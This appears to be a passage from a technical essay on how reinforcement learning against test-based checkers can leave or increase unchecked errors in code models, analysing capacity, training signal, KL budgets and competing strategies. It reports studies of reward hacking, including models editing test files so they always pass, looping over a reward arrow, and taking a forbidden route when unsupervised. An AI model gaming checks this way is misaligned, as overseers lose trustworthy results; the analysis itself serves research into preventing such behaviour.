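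Shrinking the update until performance suffers is another way to estimate how much a model needs to store. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) does this with an adapter whose few adjustable numbers control fixed patterns of change throughout the model. Training 13 such numbers (26 bytes) with reinforcement learning raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average score on six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%. Full fine-tuning reached 55.2%, so the 13 numbers provided about two thirds of the gain. The researchers suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and mainly needed to change its style, for example by writing longer answers.

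Similar compression works outside mathematics. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, wanted to guarantee how well a trained model would do on new questions. In their guarantee, a model's accuracy on new questions may fall below its accuracy in training by roughly

√(C × ln 2 / 2m),

where C is the number of bits needed to describe the update and m is the number of training questions. A guarantee is useful only if this number is small, so they needed a very short description. They first trained a four-billion-parameter model with RLVR in the ordinary way, then trained a second copy to imitate it using only 3,984 adjustable numbers, and finally rounded each number to one of five values. That takes about 3,984 × log₂ 5 ≈ 9,250 bits, or a little over a kilobyte. With 456,285 mathematics questions, the formula then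 gives a possible drop of about eight percentage points. The compressed models kept 84% to 97% of the original's accuracy across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries.

| | Approximate size in bits |
|---|---|
| Capacity of an eight-billion-parameter model, at 2 bits per parameter | 16,000,000,000 |
| Capacity of its rank-1 adapter, at 2 bits per parameter | 6,000,000 |
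| Most that the rewards could supply in Thinking Machines Lab's calculation | 320,000 |
| Update compressed by Zhu and colleagues, for a four-billion-parameter model | 9,250 |
| Update with 13 parameters, for a seven-billion-parameter model | 208 |

These figures show how little information is enough to improve a model's score. Ordinary training may change the parameters far more than it needs to. Extra capacity can also help training find a solution that needs little capacity. When Zhu and colleagues trained the tiny adapter directly with RLVR, it earned about 10% less reward than the one that learned by imitation. All three groups scored their models on whether the answers were right, so none of their results show what happened to errors that the check missed.

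### Where room could still run short

A small update could still displace something if pretraining had left the model full. A model with eight billion parameters can hold about 16 billion bits, and developers have trained one of that size on 15 trillion tokens. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 open models on obscure facts, such as the founding years of institutions. A model's size predicted its score well, and each doubling in size added about the same amount to the score. Newer models scored no higher than older ones of the same size, although Li notes that reasoning skills now fit into far fewer parameters. Pretraining therefore seems to fill whatever capacity a model has with rare facts.

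Capacity is probably both binding and rival for facts of this kind. A larger model would know more of them, and the bits that record one founding year can't record another. Some care depends on such facts. For example, to avoid the flaw in the archive importer, the coding agent needed to know that the importer's parser follows embedded instructions by default.

But the amounts are tiny. If a four-billion-parameter model were completely full and each new bit pushed out an old one, an update of 9,250 bits would remove about one bit in every 860,000. That could turn a mostly secure model into a mostly insecure one, as happened in the database experiment, only if the removed bits were the ones that kept its code secure, and a shortage of room gives no reason to expect that.

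The closest thing to crowding out in these studies comes from pretraining. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with junk text, using seven junk tokens for every useful one. When each useful fact appeared 100 times in training, the junk cut the useful knowledge stored to a twentieth. With 1,000 appearances, the model stored about 15 times as much despite the junk, which suggests that much of the original loss came from how training proceeded and not from a lack of room. A shortage of room may still explain part of the loss, because this model stored about 1.3 times less than one trained without junk on only 100 appearances. At 100 appearances, marking the useful texts with a special token reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

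The hypothesis is more plausible for small models. When Yao and colleagues rewarded both working and secure code, their half-billion-parameter model gave up far more working code on the broader security tasks than the larger one did. Yet even the small model could hold about a billion bits, so it may have lacked existing skill instead. In the experiments with tiny adapters, a three-billion-parameter model given 16 adjustable numbers made only 29% of the gain from full fine-tuning, compared with 66% for the seven-billion-parameter model given 13. If a larger model already has a skill, training only needs to bring it out, but a smaller model may have to learn it from scratch.

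Counting bits could also miss another kind of crowding, among the features a model represents. Each layer of a model turns its input into a long list of numbers, called activations, and a feature such as "this text came from a user" corresponds to a direction in the space of those lists. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. Models appear to use this to represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition.

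Superposition causes interference between features. Two random directions in n dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√n, which is 1/64 in a layer with 4,096 dimensions and 1/32 in one with 1,024. If training strengthens one feature by 10 units, the reading of another will typically shift by about 0.16 units in the wider layer and 0.31 in the narrower one. This does little harm when the two features rarely occur together, but features for building a database query and for untrusted text occur together in exactly the programs where injection is a danger. Directions could therefore be scarce and at least partly rival even in a model with unused storage capacity, and the scarcity would be worse in small models. The adapter experiments don't measure this, and there is no direct evidence for it.

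### Overwriting with room to spare

Fine-tuning often weakens abilities that a model already had, which researchers call forgetting. This can happen even when the model has spare capacity, because the gradient contains only changes that would raise the reward, and nothing in it preserves behaviour that the reward doesn't measure.

Imagine a model with just two parameters. Raising the first by one unit adds 3 to the reward and has no effect on security. Raising the second by one unit takes 1 off the reward and adds 1 to security. The gradient of the reward is therefore (3, −1), and a small step along it changes the parameters by, say, (0.3, −0.1). The effects are

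reward: 3 × 0.3 + (−1) × (−0.1) = +1.0

security: 0 × 0.3 + 1 × (−0.1) = −0.1.

The step (0.3, 0) would raise the reward by 0.9 and leave security unchanged. Training doesn't take it because the reward doesn't include security, so the model loses some security in exchange for the last tenth of the gain in reward.

There are usually many ways to update a model with billions of parameters without harming its other behaviours. The model would run out of capacity only if it had so many separate behaviours to protect that every possible update damaged one of them. The seven-billion-parameter model in the database experiment was far from that limit. A model of the same size learned both kinds of care once Yao and colleagues added the flaw detector to the reward, so a lack of capacity can't explain why training on the tests alone destroyed one of them.

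Overwriting depends on the checker, since a different reward gives a different gradient. But the model didn't have to give up care about unchecked errors to get better at avoiding checked ones, so overwriting doesn't divide a limited budget as the piece-rate explanation requires.

Reinforcement learning may overwrite less of a model than other training methods do. Tan and colleagues cite earlier findings that it changes only a small part of a network and preserves more of the original model than supervised fine-tuning does. According to *The Path Not Taken*, supervised fine-tuning changes a model's weights along their principal directions, which have the greatest effect on its output, while RLVR avoids those directions. That would leave most established behaviour intact on average, but wouldn't protect a particular habit that conflicted with the reward.

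### What a size-controlled experiment would have to show

Testing the hypothesis would require models of several sizes from one family, all pretrained on the same data. At each size, researchers would compare the original model with one copy trained on tests alone and another trained on tests and security together. If limited capacity causes displacement, training on tests alone should add fewer uncaught errors as models get larger. Training on both should create a trade-off between working code and secure code in small models but not in large ones. Yao and colleagues' results at two sizes fit the second prediction, but two sizes are too few to tell whether the difference comes from capacity or skill.

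Larger models also know more and need smaller updates. Researchers could avoid these confounds by varying the rank of the adapter on a single model. If the adapter's capacity is the limit, a rank-1 adapter should produce more uncaught errors than a rank-64 adapter that passes equally many tests. If overwriting causes the uncaught errors, the rank-64 adapter should do no better, and it might do worse because it can alter more of the model's behaviour.

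A more direct test would keep the number of parameters fixed and fill the model's spare capacity. Researchers could make copies of a model memorise different amounts of random text, measure in bits how much each had stored, and then train them all on the same tests. If capacity matters, this training should reduce care about unchecked errors more in copies closer to their limit. Each copy would need a twin that memorised the same text but wasn't trained on the tests, because memorising could itself worsen the code the model writes.

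It would also help to check whether the parameters still hold the knowledge needed to avoid unchecked errors. If a model starts writing safe queries again after a one-sentence request or a handful of examples, training made it less likely to use that knowledge but didn't erase it. Three of the coding agents that Wu and colleagues tested improved this way when the instructions asked for security, so their parameters already held some of the knowledge they hadn't been using.

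## Limited training signal and limited selection

Even if a model has spare parameters, a checker supplies limited information about its answers, and training can move the model only a limited distance towards answers that score well. Either limit could force a trade, because correcting caught errors might use up information that is also needed to correct uncaught ones, or raising the score might use up the limited change that training can make.

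### One bit per attempt

A pass/fail reward answers one yes-or-no question, so it carries at most one bit. If the model passes with probability p, the average information in the result is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 bit when p is 0.5, about 0.29 bits when p is 0.05, and close to zero when the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails.

A model may write a very long attempt before it receives that bit. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares this with pretraining, which provides the correct next token at every step. Each token supplies at most about 16 bits early in pretraining and perhaps 3 by the end. A reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens before it gets a single pass or fail, so it receives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For an agent that writes a million tokens per task, the essay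 estimates that the information gained per unit of computation is around a millionth of what pretraining provides.

Researchers disagree about how to make this comparison. Being told the right answer is always at least as informative as being told whether a guess was correct. Suppose a model gives three possible answers accurate probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Being told the right answer gives it 1.49 bits on average, while guessing and hearing "right" or "wrong" gives it 0.91. Some comparisons instead use H(p) and −log₂ p, the information a model gains from being told a right answer to which it gave probability p. This wrongly implies that reinforcement learning provides more information than supervised learning whenever p is above 0.5, because H(p) is an average over outcomes and −log₂ p is the value for a single outcome.

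Another objection, which the Oxford essay accepts, is that some bits are more useful than others. In the blog post *sft v rl* (2025), Rishabh Agarwal points out that a bit confirming a one-in-a-million success should change a model more than a bit confirming a common one. In the same post, Susan Zhang notes that the one-bit limit applies only when developers score whole answers as pass or fail, and that scoring intermediate steps would supply more bits. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that most of what pretraining teaches has little to do with any particular task, whereas every bit of a pass/fail reward concerns success at the task. That would explain why a few steps of reinforcement learning can greatly improve one skill with "little effect (or minor degradation)" on others.

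For uncaught errors, what the training signal measures matters more than how many bits it contains. No number of test results will show which of two passing programs is secure. This is neglect rather than displacement, because information about tests doesn't reduce the information available about security. A developer who adds a security detector gets a second bit from the same attempt and keeps the first. The two checks would have to share a bit only if the developer merged them into a single pass-or-fail result.

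### When every answer gets the same reward

GRPO can lose even the one bit. Within each group of G answers to the same question, it gives every answer an advantage,

A = (R − μ) / σ,

where R is the answer's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely. If every answer passes, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if every answer fails.

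Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that with pass/fail rewards the update for one question is

σ × (s₊ − s₋), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G.

Here k is the number of answers that pass, s₊ is the average parameter change that would make the passing answers more likely, and s₋ is the same for the failing ones. In a group of eight, σ is 0.5 if four answers pass, 0.33 if one passes, and 0 if none or all do. (The formula leaves out the KL penalty and the usual limits on step size.)

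If each of the G answers in a group is correct with probability p, the group is unanimous, meaning all correct or all wrong, with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small model initially solved only 0.08% of school mathematics questions, so 99.4% of groups of eight would have been entirely wrong. Putting three worked examples in the prompt raised its success rate to 18.3%, enough for 80% of groups to carry some signal. Unanimous groups remain common in ordinary training. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) found them in 59% of 16,882 training steps on competition mathematics problems, and the share grew during training.

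*DAPO* (2025), a widely used training system, works around this by discarding unanimous groups and sampling other questions until the batch is full. Those questions restore signal about caught errors but add none about uncaught errors.

When every answer in a group gets the same reward, only the KL penalty, if the developer uses one, still changes the model, pulling it back towards its starting point. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) confirmed this on 190 questions for which all 512 sampled answers had passed or all had failed. So on a task where a coding model already passes every test, training doesn't teach it security. If anything, training helps preserve the security habits the model started with.

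Training on mixed groups can change how often uncaught errors occur. The difference s₊ − s₋ favours anything that is more common in passing answers than in failing ones, whether or not the checker examines it. Yu, Li and colleagues had a separate language model judge each reasoning step in answers to 500 mathematics problems. It judged 6.6% of steps wrong in answers that reached the right result and 48.5% wrong in those that failed. GRPO rewarded the wrong steps in passing answers along with the rest. If the same pattern holds among answers to a single question, training discourages wrong steps on balance through spillover, even though the answer key doesn't cover them. An uncaught error that was more common in passing answers would instead spread because of that association, however plentiful the signal.

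### Gradient starvation

Learning to avoid one error can use up the signal for learning something else. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They found that when a network learns to classify examples, the most frequent features in the data can prevent it from learning others that are rarer but equally informative.

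Suppose a network learns to recognise correct solutions from two features, neat layout and valid reasoning. In the training data both are present in every correct solution, but layout gives a signal of 3 and reasoning a signal of only 1. The network's score for a correct solution is

m = 3a + b,

where the weights a and b start at zero. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), which falls as the score rises. At each step of training, a grows in proportion to 3q and b in proportion to q, where

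q = 1 / (1 + e^m)

is the probability that the network still gives to the wrong label.

At first q is 0.5 and the network learns from both features. The weight on layout grows three times as fast as the weight on reasoning, and each unit of it adds three times as much to the score, so layout soon accounts for nine tenths of the score. By the time the score m reaches 5, q has fallen to 0.0067 and the network learns from either feature 75 times more slowly than at the start. The weight on reasoning is then only 0.5, but it would have had to reach 5 to give the same score if reasoning had been the only feature. When the network sees a correct solution without the layout feature, it is 62% confident in the right label, while a network trained on reasoning alone would be 99% confident.

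*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) formally defines this effect as one feature starving another when strengthening the first lowers the network's final response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified network with two features of unequal strength whose learning is linked. It also demonstrates the effect in a network trained to separate two crescents of points. When the crescents overlapped slightly horizontally, the network learned a curved boundary that followed their shape. When a small shift opened a narrow gap between them, a nearly straight boundary was enough to separate them, and the network almost completely ignored vertical position. Longer training and several standard remedies made no difference. A penalty on large output scores restored the curve by holding back the stronger feature, which let the weaker one grow.

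Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, looked for the same effect in a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained on artificial code. It learned the fixed symbols first, and for a while the gradients for variable names stayed small even though the model was still getting them wrong. They propose that this happens because of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. An earlier token that receives almost no attention also receives almost no gradient, so attention focused on punctuation is slow to shift. The delay ended when the model suddenly began learning about variables much faster. Knowing where semicolons go doesn't help predict a variable's name, so the loss on those names remained and the model could still learn from it.

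Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found that a successful shortcut can even help a model learn the real rule faster. They trained small transformers to decide whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even. In some training sets, checking only whether the largest number was odd or even gave the right answer 90% of the time. Among models with two layers and two attention heads, 23 of 30 trained on such data learned the real rule, compared with none of 30 when the shortcut was right only half the time. Chou and Hoang suggest that the shortcut quickly removed the loss on the examples it got right, so the examples it got wrong dominated the gradient. By the end of training, the examples it got wrong were producing about 17 times as much gradient as the others.

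An uncaught error can't be an exception of this kind because it never adds to the loss. If a coding model finds a shortcut that passes every test, no training signal remains to show what the shortcut gets wrong. Proposed remedies have the same problem. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) identifies hard examples by a smaller model's loss and repeats them in training, but a program with an uncaught flaw doesn't look hard by that measure.

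Gradient starvation is the closest thing in this section to a limited supply of training signal. Once one feature has removed the loss on an example, that loss can't teach another feature. But starvation can only keep a model from learning new care, not remove care the model already has. In the example, the weight on reasoning still rose from 0 to 0.5, though it could have reached 5. A model that begins training with good security habits wouldn't lose them this way, so starvation can't explain the rise in injection flaws in the database experiment.

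### Conflicting gradients

Training can remove existing care when gradients conflict, meaning that an update that helps one objective raises the loss on another. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of two losses, a small step of size η that reduces the first changes the second by about

−η × (g₁ · g₂).

If the dot product g₁ · g₂ is negative, the second loss rises. Researchers usually report the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for gradients in exactly opposite directions to 1 for gradients in the same direction.

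In the two-parameter example of overwriting, the gradients conflicted only mildly. The reward's gradient was (3, −1) and security's was (0, 1), which gives a cosine similarity of −0.32. A step of (0.3, 0.1) would have improved both, raising the reward by 0.8 and security by 0.1. Some small step will improve both objectives unless their gradients point in exactly opposite directions, in which case improving one worsens the other. But finding a step that improves both requires both gradients, and a checker that only runs tests provides only the reward's.

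Chou and Hoang measured how close their models came to that point by comparing the gradient from examples where the shortcut worked with the gradient from the exceptions. Early in training, the two were almost exactly opposed in every setting. With the shortcut right 90% of the time, models with one layer and one attention head ended at −0.98, and none learned the real rule. Models with two layers and two heads ended at about 0.10 on average if they learned the rule and −0.65 if they didn't. The second layer therefore seems to have eased a real shortage. But ending the conflict between the gradients wasn't enough for a model to learn the rule, since models of that size trained with a shortcut that worked half the time also ended near 0.12 and never learned it.

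Every training example in that experiment had a label, so both kinds of error were caught. To study uncaught errors, researchers would need to compare the gradient of the test reward with the gradient of a security score used only for measurement. The database experiment gives indirect evidence, because its seven-billion-parameter model improved on both tests and security when trained on the combined reward. For most of that training, then, the two gradients can't have been exactly opposed.

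### How far selection moves a model

Training against a checker can also be seen as selecting among answers the model could already give. KL divergence measures how far this selection has moved the model's distribution of answers. If that divergence is limited, selecting more strongly for one quality might leave less room to select for another.

The simplest case is best-of-N, in which a developer samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Let u be the share of the model's possible answers that score below a given answer. For one random answer, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of N, the density of u is N × u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density among the selected answers. The average of ln u for the best of N is −1/N, so the divergence is

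ln N + (N − 1) × (−1/N) = ln N − (N − 1)/N nats.

For N = 16 this is about 1.84 nats, and for N = 512 it is only 5.24. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) explains that the formula is in general an upper limit, which best-of-N reaches only under certain conditions. The calculation above assumes that no two answers tie.

A pass/fail check gives many answers the same score. If a share p of the model's answers pass, keeping only the passing ones moves the distribution by ln(1/p) nats, and sampling more answers can't move it any further. When half of the answers pass, the shift is 0.69 nats.

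In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a constant β times the KL divergence. The penalty grows with each nat of divergence but doesn't cap the total. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how small this penalty can be. With β at 0.001 and a reward of 1 for passing, the ideal solution would multiply the odds of a passing answer over a failing one by e^1000. Taking a model from passing 1% of the time to always passing requires ln 100 = 4.6 nats, which reduces the reward by 0.0046, while the additional passes increase it by 0.99. Real training stops far short of the ideal solution, but probably not because of the KL penalty.

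The counts from the database experiment, if treated as probabilities, support the same conclusion. Raising the share of working programs from 65% to 87% requires a shift of at least 0.13 nats, while cutting the share of programs free of the flaw from 88% to 6% requires at least 1.80 nats. The first figure is probably too low because some tasks are harder than others. Even so, if the total shift had been tightly limited, so much of it would hardly have gone toward making the programs less secure.

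### Spending a KL budget on one quality

Suppose, all the same, that the KL divergence has a firm cap of D nats. Let X be an answer's checked quality and Y its unchecked quality. Across the model's answers, both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. Unchecked quality can then be written as

Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²) × Z,

where Z is the part of Y that has nothing to do with X.

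Raising the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1 by an amount m costs at least m²/2 nats, and shifting the whole distribution by m achieves that minimum, as *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) proves. A developer who spends the whole budget on checked quality can therefore raise it by

m = √(2D).

Selection on X has no effect on Z, so unchecked quality changes by ρ√(2D).

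If the developer rewards both qualities equally, selection acts on their sum, which has a variance of 2 + 2ρ. The budget raises the sum by √(2D) of its standard deviations, or √(2D) × √(2 + 2ρ). Half of that goes to each quality, so each rises by √((1 + ρ)D). With D = 2, the results are:

| Correlation | Checked quality, rewarded alone | Unchecked quality, unrewarded | Each quality, rewarded equally |
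|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +1.73 |
| 0 | +2.0 | 0 | +1.41 |
| −0.3 | +2.0 | −0.6 | +1.18 |

When the correlation is 0.5, unchecked quality improves by 1.0 even though it isn't rewarded, which is 0.73 less than it would improve if both qualities were rewarded equally. With no correlation, the whole budget goes to checked quality and unchecked quality doesn't change. Unchecked quality gets worse only when the correlation is negative.

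The size of the KL budget does not explain that loss. If a shortage caused it, the loss should shrink as the budget grows, but raising D from 2 to 8 doubles it from 0.6 to 1.2. The budget does not force the loss either, since equal rewards improve both qualities even at a correlation of −0.3. A limited budget can explain why a quality improves less than it otherwise would, but the quality gets worse only if the correlation is negative.

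Replacing the cap with a price removes part of the trade-off too. If the qualities are uncorrelated, the cost of raising them by m₁ and m₂ is

β × (m₁² + m₂²) / 2,

which is Holmstrom and Milgrom's separable case again. Adding a reward for unchecked quality then leaves the gain in checked quality unchanged, whereas under the cap it falls from 2.0 to 1.41.

### When the correlation changes sign

The normal model assumes that the correlation between checked and unchecked quality stays the same however strong the selection is. But a positive correlation among ordinary answers may disappear among the highest-scoring ones. Most answers differ in general competence, which improves both qualities. Among answers that already do well on the checked quality, the highest-scoring ones may be those that exploit quirks of the checker.

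Yu, Wu and Block (2026) show in *From Curiosity to Caution* that using a reward model to choose among more answers can eventually lower accuracy. They sampled up to 512 answers per question from a three-billion-parameter model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. On school mathematics, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On harder and more varied reasoning questions, which a reward model is more likely to misjudge, accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. Under the normal model, a positive correlation would have kept accuracy rising. Yu, Wu and Block attribute the decline to unusual answers that the reward model overrates for surface features such as formatting.

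A small change to the normal model reproduces the rise and fall. Suppose the average unchecked quality of answers with checked quality x is 0.5x − 0.125x². The overall correlation can still be 0.5, but shifting checked quality by m now changes unchecked quality by

0.5m − 0.125m².

Unchecked quality reaches its greatest gain, 0.5, at D = 2, where m = 2. The gain falls to zero at D = 8, and beyond that unchecked quality is worse than at the start. Best-of-N would need about 8,000 samples to reach 8 nats, but reinforcement learning can select repeatedly from a distribution it has already shifted.

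The correlation between passing the tests and being secure may also have changed sign in the database experiment. Before training, 50 of the 55 programs that passed the tests were free of the injection flaw (91%), as were 25 of the 30 that failed (83%), so keeping only the programs that passed would have made the collection slightly more secure. After training on the tests alone, 3 of the 74 programs that passed were free of the flaw (4%), compared with 2 of the 11 that failed (18%). These counts are small and come from programs written for different tasks, while the correlation that matters for training is among answers to the same task. Researchers could measure that correlation directly by sampling many programs per task at several points in training and checking at each point whether the programs that pass are more or less secure than those that fail.

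## Competition between learned strategies

The probabilities of all the answers a model could give to a question always add up to one, so training can make some answers more likely only by making others less likely. The same limit applies to strategies, the learned ways of producing an answer, such as working a problem out or guessing from surface features. If a shortcut produces a larger share of a model's answers, other strategies, possibly including careful work, must produce a smaller share.

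### How a strategy gains or loses ground

Suppose a model has a few strategies for a certain kind of question. Strategy i produces a share pᵢ of the answers, and the checker passes a fraction rᵢ of them. The average pass rate is

r̄ = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + …

A small update should raise this average without moving the shares far. If KL divergence measures the movement, the best update multiplies each share by e^(ηrᵢ), where η is the step size, and then rescales the shares so that they add up to one:

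new pᵢ = pᵢe^(ηrᵢ) / (p₁e^(ηr₁) + p₂e^(ηr₂) + …).

When η is small, e^(ηrᵢ) is close to 1 + ηrᵢ, and the denominator is close to 1 + ηr̄. The share therefore changes by about

η × pᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄).

A strategy's share grows if its pass rate is above the current average and shrinks if it is below. This follows the replicator equation, which also describes natural selection. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the equation for GRPO with KL regularisation.

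The equation is easiest to use if each strategy's pass rate stays fixed while the shares change. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that reinforcement learning moved models towards the reasoning patterns that succeeded most often, while each pattern's success rate often hardly changed. Pass rates were less stable in the database experiment, where the model wrote more insecure programs after training on tests alone and also got better at making them work. Programs with the injection flaw passed the tests 50% of the time before this training (5 of 10) and 89% afterwards (71 of 80).

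### Three strategies under one checker

Suppose careful work produces 40% of a model's answers and passes 90% of the time. A shortcut produces 12% and passes 80% of the time, and sloppy work produces 48% and passes 17.5% of the time. The average pass rate is

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.8 + 0.48 × 0.175 = 0.54.

Careful work and the shortcut are both above the initial average of 54%, so both grow at first, and sloppy work shrinks. This raises the average. Once it passes 80%, the shortcut is below average and starts to decline.

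Suppose also that uncaught errors occur in 5% of careful answers, 40% of shortcut answers and 30% of sloppy ones. Training time in the table is the number of updates multiplied by η.

| Training time | Careful work | Shortcut | Sloppy work | Average pass rate | Answers with an uncaught error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 12% | 48% | 54% | 21% |
| 2.8 (shortcut peaks) | 72% | 16% | 12% | 80% | 14% |
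| 10 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 89% | 8% |
| 30 | 99% | 1% | 0% | 90% | 6% |

Uncaught errors fall even while the shortcut is becoming more common, because sloppy work is declining much faster. The shortcut then takes a long time to disappear because its pass rate is only ten points below that of careful work. If the developer stops training before time 7.8, the shortcut is still more common than it was at the start.

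A shortcut that passes 95% of the time would instead grow faster than careful work throughout training and end up producing nearly every answer. About 40% of answers would then contain an uncaught error, almost twice as many as before training. This is displacement, and it happens because the shortcut passes the checker more often than careful work does.

If the shortcut and careful work both pass 90% of the time, training doesn't remove the shortcut. The ratio of shortcut to careful work stays at 3 to 10, so once sloppy work has gone, the shortcut produces 23% of the answers. Grading against an answer key creates this kind of tie whenever faulty reasoning reaches the right result as often as sound reasoning. Even a small penalty on careful work can then make the shortcut more common. If the developer takes 0.02 off the reward for careful work because its answers are longer, careful work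 produces only 31% of the answers by time 100, instead of 77%.

Starting frequency matters more in training without the KL term. The gradient for each strategy is then proportional to pᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄), so a common strategy gets a larger update than a rare one with the same pass rate. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves that under this rule, strategies with less than the highest reward die out, and the more common of two equally rewarded strategies keeps extending its lead. For GRPO, Rad and colleagues find that the correct strategy with the largest initial share eventually takes over completely.

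Rad and colleagues also conclude that an imperfect checker's mistakes slow learning but don't change where it ends, as long as the checker passes right answers more often than wrong ones. However, their model gives every wrong answer the same chance of passing. In the example with the 95% shortcut, the checker initially passes 90% of careful answers and only 33% of all other answers, yet the shortcut still wins. The outcome depends on how often the checker passes the best shortcut, which an average over all bad answers can hide.

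### Strategies that bundle behaviours together

Training that selects a strategy for its behaviour on checked tasks also selects its behaviour on other tasks. Barzdukas and colleagues built a small demonstration of this with a one-billion-parameter model and multiple-choice science questions, each labelled A or B. They first taught the model two personas, which it used about equally often. "Alice" answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse.

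The researchers then used reinforcement learning on A questions only. The model began to answer as Alice every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the questions were the same apart from the label. Training on B questions instead had the reverse effect. The model kept the ability to answer, since it answered the same questions under the other label.

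Competition for probability forced a loss here only because the researchers had given the model no persona that answered both kinds of question. If the mixture had included one, training on A questions would not have favoured Alice over it, and adding a few B questions would have favoured it over both the other personas. The demonstration is artificial, as Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge, and real strategies are rarely labelled by name.

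### Rare strategies and small groups

The replicator equation describes the average effect of training, but GRPO sees only a handful of answers to each question. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often this leaves a rare correct strategy out. Let μ be the probability that an answer is correct, and τ the probability that it is correct and uses the rare strategy. In a group of N answers, the chance that GRPO updates the model without having sampled the rare strategy is

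(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N.

The first term is the chance that the rare strategy doesn't appear in a group. The other two subtract unanimous groups, which produce no update. With μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.05, the chance that a group produces an update without including the rare strategy is 45% for groups of 2, 66% for groups of 8, 19% for groups of 32 and 0.1% for groups of 128. The risk is greatest at intermediate sizes because very small groups often produce no update and very large ones usually include the rare strategy.

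When an update makes the sampled correct answers more likely, it must make other answers less likely, and these can include correct answers outside the sampled group. Plyusov and colleagues show that the total probability of correct answers can rise while the total probability of unsampled correct answers falls.

They looked for the same pattern in a seven-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, measuring how often a single attempt was right and how often at least one of 256 attempts was.

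| | One attempt | At least one of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
| F-GRPO, groups of 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% |

With groups of 8 answers, training more than tripled the model's accuracy on a single attempt but left it unable to solve some problems it could previously solve in 256 tries. F-GRPO reduces this decline by giving less weight to questions the model already answers well. It multiplies the update by (1 − the share of correct answers in the group)^γ, with γ usually set to 0.5. Both measures improved without extra sampling, so higher single-attempt accuracy didn't require solving fewer problems in 256 tries.

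These results concern correct solutions in general, and nobody checked whether the lost ones were more careful. A fall in the second measure also doesn't always mean that a model has lost alternative solutions. Plyusov and colleagues saw a similar fall in mazes with only one correct path each. Still, if the most careful way to solve a problem is also rare, small groups put it at a disadvantage even when it always passes.

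A strategy that the model never samples can't grow, because its share is zero. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to play small grid games that have a visible reward and a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. In one game, an agent should complete laps of a track but earns reward for crossing arrows. The models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. At the two largest sizes, the visible reward reached about 22 while the hidden score stayed near zero, compared with roughly 50 for completing laps. Neither prompts that encouraged exploration nor rewards for varied output prevented such shortcuts.

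Before training, the same models scored near the bottom on both measures, so this is mostly a case of neglect. In another game, where an agent can take a forbidden route when no supervisor is present, training on the visible reward raised the 14-billion-parameter model's visible reward to about 40 and its hidden score to about 25, which still left a large shortfall on the hidden goal.

### A shortcut that starts at one per cent

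*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows displacement much more clearly. The researchers gave models arithmetic puzzles as two program files. A model could pass by solving the puzzle or by editing the files, for example so that the test always returned "true". They rewarded passing and separately recorded whether the model had solved the puzzle.

Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then took models that hadn't cheated and, before reinforcement learning, fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model. The stronger model had cheated in about 1.2% of these solutions without being asked to. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated, but reinforcement learning quickly made cheating common in some of them. One seven-billion-parameter model ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles.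 When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the training, that model hardly cheated and solved about 78% of the puzzles.

Both versions of the model had the same size, checker and reinforcement learning, so a limit on any of those can't explain why only one stopped trying to solve the puzzles. The versions differed in whether they started with a shortcut that reliably passed the checker. Unlike gradient starvation, this competition between strategies can remove care that a model already has.

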